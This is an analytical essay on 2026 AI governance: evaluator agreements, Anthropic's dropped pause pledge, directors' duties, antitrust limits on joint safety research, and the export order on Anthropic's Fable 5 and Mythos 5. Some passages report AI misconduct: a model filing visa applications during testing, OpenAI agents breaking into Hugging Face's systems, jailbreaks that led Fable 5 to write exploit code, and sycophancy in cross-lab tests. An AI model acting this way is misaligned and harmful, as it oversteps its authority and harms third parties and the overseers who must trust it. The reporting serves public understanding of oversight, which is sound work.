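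Accenture is a less independent choice. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own policy, evaluators should not hold equity in those companies. Holding shares would create an obvious conflict of interest, and a valuable partnership might create one too.

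OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

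OpenAI linked these agreements to the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the agreements plausibly meet the Accord. But he argues that they fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On his reading, a company can satisfy the Accord while doing less than it had already promised in public.

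Outside access has also caused trouble inside OpenAI. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak up. If that fear is widespread, evaluators may not learn what the staff know, even if they receive every document they request.

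The government has added some pressure. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force whose leaders include the FTC chairman. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

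On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, since the companies "will aim to" have each committee review compliance by the same date.

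These deadlines make failure easier to see. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord, but also calls the Accord nonbinding. A company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring a weak auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave her question open.

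The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. This could produce common audit standards, but it may also attract lawsuits, because competitors that set standards together can raise antitrust concerns. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

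### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made a firmer promise than any of these. It would pause training more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

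Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but the political mood in Washington had turned against regulation. The company also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It doubted that any single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against thieves working for a major state.

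In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models. Outsiders check some of this work, and Anthropic says METR has taken part in several reviews of the reports.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME he worried that without the old thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A blunter objection is that Anthropic kept the pledge while it required little sacrifice and gave it up when it might have required a real one.

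Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for a company acting alone, and it supports the case for rules that bind its competitors too. But a promise that lapses when a competitor gets close is of little use to a foreign government, which would want to know that the company would stop even when stopping would hurt its business.

The revision probably did not even break the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed them promised not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. That promise is in paragraph IV, and the commitments allow companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. So a company could arguably withdraw the most important Seoul promise and still comply with the document.

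### What directors may spend on safety

Anthropic's reasons concerned competition, testing and politics, not the threat of a shareholder lawsuit. Directors of American companies seldom need to fear a lawsuit over spending on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, a court will generally uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose.

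An Illinois court applied similar reasoning in 1968, in *Shlensky v. Wrigley*. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because the team refused to install lights for night games, which other teams had found profitable. The team's president reportedly thought night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case, partly because a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team.

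If an AI company's board decided to spend $200 million a year on safety research with its competitors, the directors could say that the company would use the results, that customers want reliable products, or that a disaster at any developer would lead to harsh regulation for all of them. A court would probably accept any of these reasons. The sum is also plausible. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is at least $200 million a year each, and $200 million is a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing.

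Delaware law lets directors donate company money for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes, and the state's courts ask whether the gift was reasonable.

People who believe in a strict duty to maximise profit often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which Michigan's highest court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and spoke of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The court ordered a dividend of about $19 million, but it refused to block his factory expansion, which he had also justified as a benefit to the public.

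A Delaware case from 2010, *eBay v. Newmark*, is closer to the problem that AI companies might face. The two controlling owners of craigslist, a classified advertising website, adopted defences against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's culture of public service after their deaths. The court struck down the main defence because directors of an ordinary company cannot openly use such measures for a purpose unrelated to the shareholders' financial interests. In both cases the people in control had more or less disclaimed profit as their aim, which a well-advised board would avoid doing when explaining a safety programme.

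Shareholders can also sue directors for doing too little about safety. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, an American manufacturer, killed three people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The duty is narrow, since directors only have to make a good-faith effort to oversee the most important risks. But it suggests that a prudent board would already want most of what the Accord's board committees require.

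A public benefit corporation has still more freedom. Only shareholders can sue over how its directors balance profit against its public purpose, so people harmed by a model cannot bring such a suit. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2% of the total. A stock market listing would therefore let many more investors sue Anthropic, but they would still have to overcome a presumption much like the business judgment rule.

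Investors have stronger remedies outside court. They can refuse to provide more money, sell their shares or vote for new directors. A frontier developer that needs billions of dollars for its next model has to take a refusal of funding seriously. Votes matter less at Meta and Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra voting power and can outvote all other shareholders.

The claim that shareholder duty forbids costly cooperation is false for most kinds of safety research. It is stronger in extreme cases, such as giving a competitor the company's best model and getting nothing back. The claim would fail entirely if a statute required the cooperation, because directors may not knowingly break the law to increase profits. Without a statute or a contract, however, a board that joins a research programme remains free to withdraw the following year.

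### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 gave two American states an unusual chance to impose conditions. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return. Investors later wanted ordinary shares, but state attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's assets end up serving private owners. OpenAI was a Delaware non-profit based in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object.

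OpenAI planned to end its non-profit's control of the business but dropped the plan in May 2025. On 28 October it completed a reorganisation that made the business a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%.

In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
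- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce risks, and can even halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation but can attend its board meetings.
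- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Under these conditions, OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard profit when they decide whether a model is safe to release. This is the opposite of what shareholder duty is commonly said to require.

It may be difficult to prove that directors have failed to do so, because they could delay a safety measure for commercial reasons and describe the delay as good for the mission. The foundation is also not very independent of the corporation it controls. When the reorganisation took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, though the conditions required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not.

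Still, this agreement differs from all three sets of voluntary commitments because the attorneys general are public officials who can go to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and Bonta alleged that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He also accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators soon afterwards, although it was already negotiating with them in October.

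Governments could not easily repeat this bargain with other companies. The two states had power over OpenAI because it had begun as a charity and wanted something from them. Google, Meta and Nvidia have always been ordinary companies. The conditions also concern how OpenAI makes its own decisions about safety, and do not require it to share research or work with anybody else.

### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

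To guard against shareholder pressure, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors. The number it elects is due to grow to a majority of the board over time. Those directors could then outvote the ones chosen by investors on an expensive safety measure, even if investors owned nearly all the company.

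A large enough majority of shareholders can change the rules of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. The trust is also not accountable to any government. If the US government promised China that Anthropic would join a research programme, the trustees might favour this, but the government could not instruct them to vote for it.

Anthropic has filed for a Nasdaq listing, and OpenAI may follow. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for an offering that might value it at up to $1 trillion, and Altman called a listing the company's most likely path.

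A stock market listing would increase the pressure for profits, but it could also make some safety promises more enforceable. Under American securities law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A false claim about safety testing could therefore cost a company more in its share prospectus than in a pledge to the White House. Lawyers will word the prospectus cautiously for this reason. Investors who win such a case receive money for their losses, but the company can still abandon its safety research.

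## Safety research shared between competing companies

Securities law can hold a company liable for a false statement about safety, but it cannot make the company share what it has learned. AI developers still share some safety research with their rivals, though much less than a shared safety agenda would need, partly to protect their trade secrets and partly because American competition law restricts what competitors may agree to do.

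### What developers share now

Companies share safety research mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association they will use to coordinate on the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists these six as its members. The list does not include xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the Accord, or any Chinese developer.

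The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models. It started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every five hours in the first half of 2026. Because the grants go to outsiders, the companies can support this work without showing one another their own research.

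In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The agreement is voluntary. Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how often members exchange reports.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings that August.

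OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). On questions meant to test whether a model makes up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

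Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations where they could misbehave. It judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Most of the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

Each model in the exercise was tested with instruments that its developer did not control, which had also been the main virtue of the T-3 test in 1969. The exercise did not rank the models fairly, though, because each company had designed its tests with its own models in mind. An outsider could also have repeated much of the work, since the models were already on sale. Testing a rival's model before release would be more useful because the developer could still fix the problems the rival found. Felstead (2026),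 in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. Commercial secrecy could explain their absence equally well, because access to an unreleased model would show a competitor what the developer was planning to release.

### What a company can publish

A company can publish how its model behaves, or let inspectors test it, without revealing how it trained the model. The 2025 findings included how often Claude declined to answer, but not the data or rewards that made it so cautious. A company can also publish the design of a test, or a technique for examining a model's internal workings that other researchers can try on models with public weights.

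Some of these results are still better kept private for a while. A working jailbreak helps attackers until developers have blocked it. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass the test without being any safer. In both cases, a developer could share the details with a rival in confidence.

Research on how to train a safer model is harder to share. Other developers can use it only if they know what data the company used, how it rewarded the model and at what stage of training it did so. The same details may help them build a more capable product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, jointly published a way to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw it partly as safety research, because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want a machine to do. OpenAI later used the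 method to make ChatGPT. A company that foresaw the method's value might not have published it with a competitor.

The reasoning text that many models write before they answer is useful safety evidence because developers read it for signs of deception, but a competitor could also use it to train its own model. When OpenAI began hiding this text from users in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. A company could publish how often it found deception and let an outside evaluator read the text under a confidentiality agreement.

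Trade secret law lets a company share information with an evaluator, or even a rival, under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue anyone who steals it or discloses it in breach of a duty, but not a competitor who discovers the same thing independently or works it out from a product bought lawfully.

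The law therefore does not stop a company from sharing its own secrets. A developer that withholds a safety result because it is a trade secret has made a business decision, unless the information belongs to a customer or supplier. Caution is sensible because engineers who have seen a rival's method cannot forget it, and their employer may face a lawsuit if its next model seems to use it. Employees have much less choice than the company. The Act protects them when they report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not when they talk to an outside evaluator.

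### Three agreements under competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it, because there is no agreement. When competitors do agree on something, courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, as illegal "per se", without weighing benefits and harms.

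The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private plaintiffs, who can normally recover three times their losses. Reassurance from a federal agency therefore does not remove all the risk.

If a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model and sends the rival the prompt with a suggested repair, the exchange would almost certainly be legal under antitrust law's rule of reason, because neither company has agreed to produce less or charge more and both products improve. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends that statement as a template for AI.

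The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information for cybersecurity purposes. Information about a jailbreak that helps hackers probably qualifies. A finding that a model behaves better when it picks up signs that it is being tested may not, although Felstead sees some merit in reading the Act to cover safety research. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so companies can rely on it only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

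The developer should leave its commercial plans out of the message. If it told the rival when it would release the repaired model, the two companies could avoid competing on release dates.

Several developers might agree to run the same test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Customers and governments could then compare the results, and one company's researchers might notice what another's had missed. The agreement could also harm competition, because large companies might design a test that smaller ones could not afford or set a pass mark that happened to suit their own models. A court would apply the rule of reason and examine the details of the agreement.

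The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying joint research, including experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of their project, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. Developers would be fairly safe if they agreed only to run the test and publish the scores, leaving each company to decide what to do about a bad result.

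**Jointly delaying a release.** If the developers also agreed not to release any model that failed the test, they would be limiting output. Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop training it. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and nobody would resume until the models met certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which carry very different legal risks:

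| Version | How it works | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company promises the same auditor that it will pause when told | Uncertain, because one company's failure would still halt another's work |
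| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None, as long as companies only do what the law requires |

Companies could try to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason to an agreement to pause. The Supreme Court applied that rule to college sports in 1984 because teams cannot play one another without common rules. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since they already sell models without such an agreement.

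Even the rule of reason might not help them. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. An unnamed competition expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition. Developers could reply that a safer model is a better product, which courts recognise as a benefit. That argument works when safety means fewer wrong answers for customers, but it is weaker when safety means preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the model.

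The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not fill this gap, because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. He also suggests an exemption for information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law.

The FTC and the Justice Department could act without Congress. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026. A company with a definite plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states how it would apply the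 law to that plan.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

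Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted developers to coordinate a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Recognising that this might break competition law, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. But Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

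Amodei and Altman could both be right, because they were describing different activities. Companies can share information about vulnerabilities and test one another's models without a waiver, but they probably need a waiver or a law to agree on a slower pace. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

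The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety but had apparently issued none by early December. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said real safety cooperation needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

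Smaller companies and outside critics shared Ferguson's suspicion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's lead is a good reason not to let the leading companies decide the pace by themselves, though Amodei's fears may still be sincere and correct.

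Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down alone. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the executives' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

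The case may be difficult to win. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. But a weak lawsuit can still make company lawyers nervous about the next joint project, even a legal one.

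Developers have meanwhile slowed down on their own. Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Amodei also thinks that competition for staff can spread good practices without any agreement. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies often became more interested in the practice as a result. Mowshowitz likes this effect but doubts that it outweighs the harm, because Anthropic has to stay in the race to produce it, which encourages others to race too.

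In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei emphasized legislation more. He proposed, among other things, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He wrote that only a legal mandate could "ensure universal compliance". It would also solve the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Congress had passed no new law by then.

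### How fluorocarbon producers shared their tests

Chemical companies had much stronger legal reasons to cooperate in 1987. They made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban.

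The threat of regulation affected research even before the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s, mostly stopped around 1980 when further American restrictions seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as international controls approached. By then chemists knew of several promising compounds, but nobody could sell them widely without showing that they were safe to breathe. The tests included exposing rats to a compound for two years, so they were slow and expensive.

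In December 1987 more than a dozen producers from several countries set up the Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing. The companies paid for the work themselves, and they shared and published the results. They began with two compounds, HFC-134a and HCFC-123. They did not share their manufacturing processes, and DuPont and its British rival ICI raced to build the first factories for HFC-134a.

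The programme also produced unwelcome results. In 1991 it reported benign tumours in rats that had inhaled HCFC-123, and DuPont cut its recommended exposure limit for workers from 100 parts per million to 10. A producer testing the compound alone might have been tempted to delay reporting the tumours, but in the shared programme its competitors already had the results.

The Protocol gave every producer the same reason to take part by shrinking the market for CFCs on a fixed timetable. A company could not gain much by staying out and continuing to sell them. Each producer also needed the same safety data to sell its substitutes. The joint tests helped new products reach the market sooner, which made the programme much easier to reconcile with competition law than an agreement to delay a product would be.

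AI developers could divide their work in a similar way, by sharing tests and keeping their training methods private, but they would save less. One set of rat studies on HFC-134a served every producer, whereas developers would learn little about GPT from a test of Claude, and each would have to run the tests again on every new model. They could still share the cost of designing good tests and checking that they work. A government could strengthen the incentive to share by requiring test results before release, because every developer would then need a test that regulators accepted.

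## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

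### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They were one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

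Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

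Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so for four days some foreigners could use the version with fewer safeguards while the safer one still needed a licence. The department probably found it easier to approve a short list of organisations than a product for the general public.

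On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### Reasons given and withheld

Lutnick said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter did not describe the technical evidence. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak.

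Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter".

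Anthropic later tested other models on the problems in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

How much these tests matter depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do from restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's tests are relevant only to the first reason. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more respect than its critics give it, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But if a Chinese model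 already had this ability, restricting Fable 5 would have achieved little.

Officials may have had other evidence. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts.

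On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick who had evaluated the models, whether other models had faced the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the original and the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI was worried about the underlying model's abilities, but the government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

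### Deemed exports and is-informed letters

Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if the technology never leaves the country. This is called a deemed export. A similar rule on "deemed re-exports" applies when someone abroad releases the technology to a national of a third country.

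"Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national", the phrase most accounts of the order use. It excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, so a Chinese engineer with a green card would not have needed a licence to use Fable 5 in San Francisco. It includes companies incorporated abroad.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company, usually in confidence, that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It often follows them with public rules.

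Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section requires for identifying such technology.

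The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for this concern. The order's scope is harder to justify, because it covered Canadians and Britons as well as people from the listed countries. The department could reply that a Chinese spy would be unlikely to sign up under a Chinese name, but that reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive product.

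### Is using a model an export?

Fable 5's users send text to Anthropic's computers and receive text back. The model's weights never leave those computers. For years the department had advised companies that such remote use was not an export. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

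The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model may partly amount to transferring it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this theory unconvincing under the existing rules. The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. BIS has also written that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Another theory is that a particular answer might be controlled technology, for example if it helped someone build a restricted product. But Lutnick's letter restricted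 the models and did not identify any such answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on the argument.

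The department's later rules do not settle it either. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new chip controls and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation it had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the only export category written for the weights of advanced models. The new restrictions that BIS summarises in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) all concern chips and data centres.

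### Published work and fundamental research

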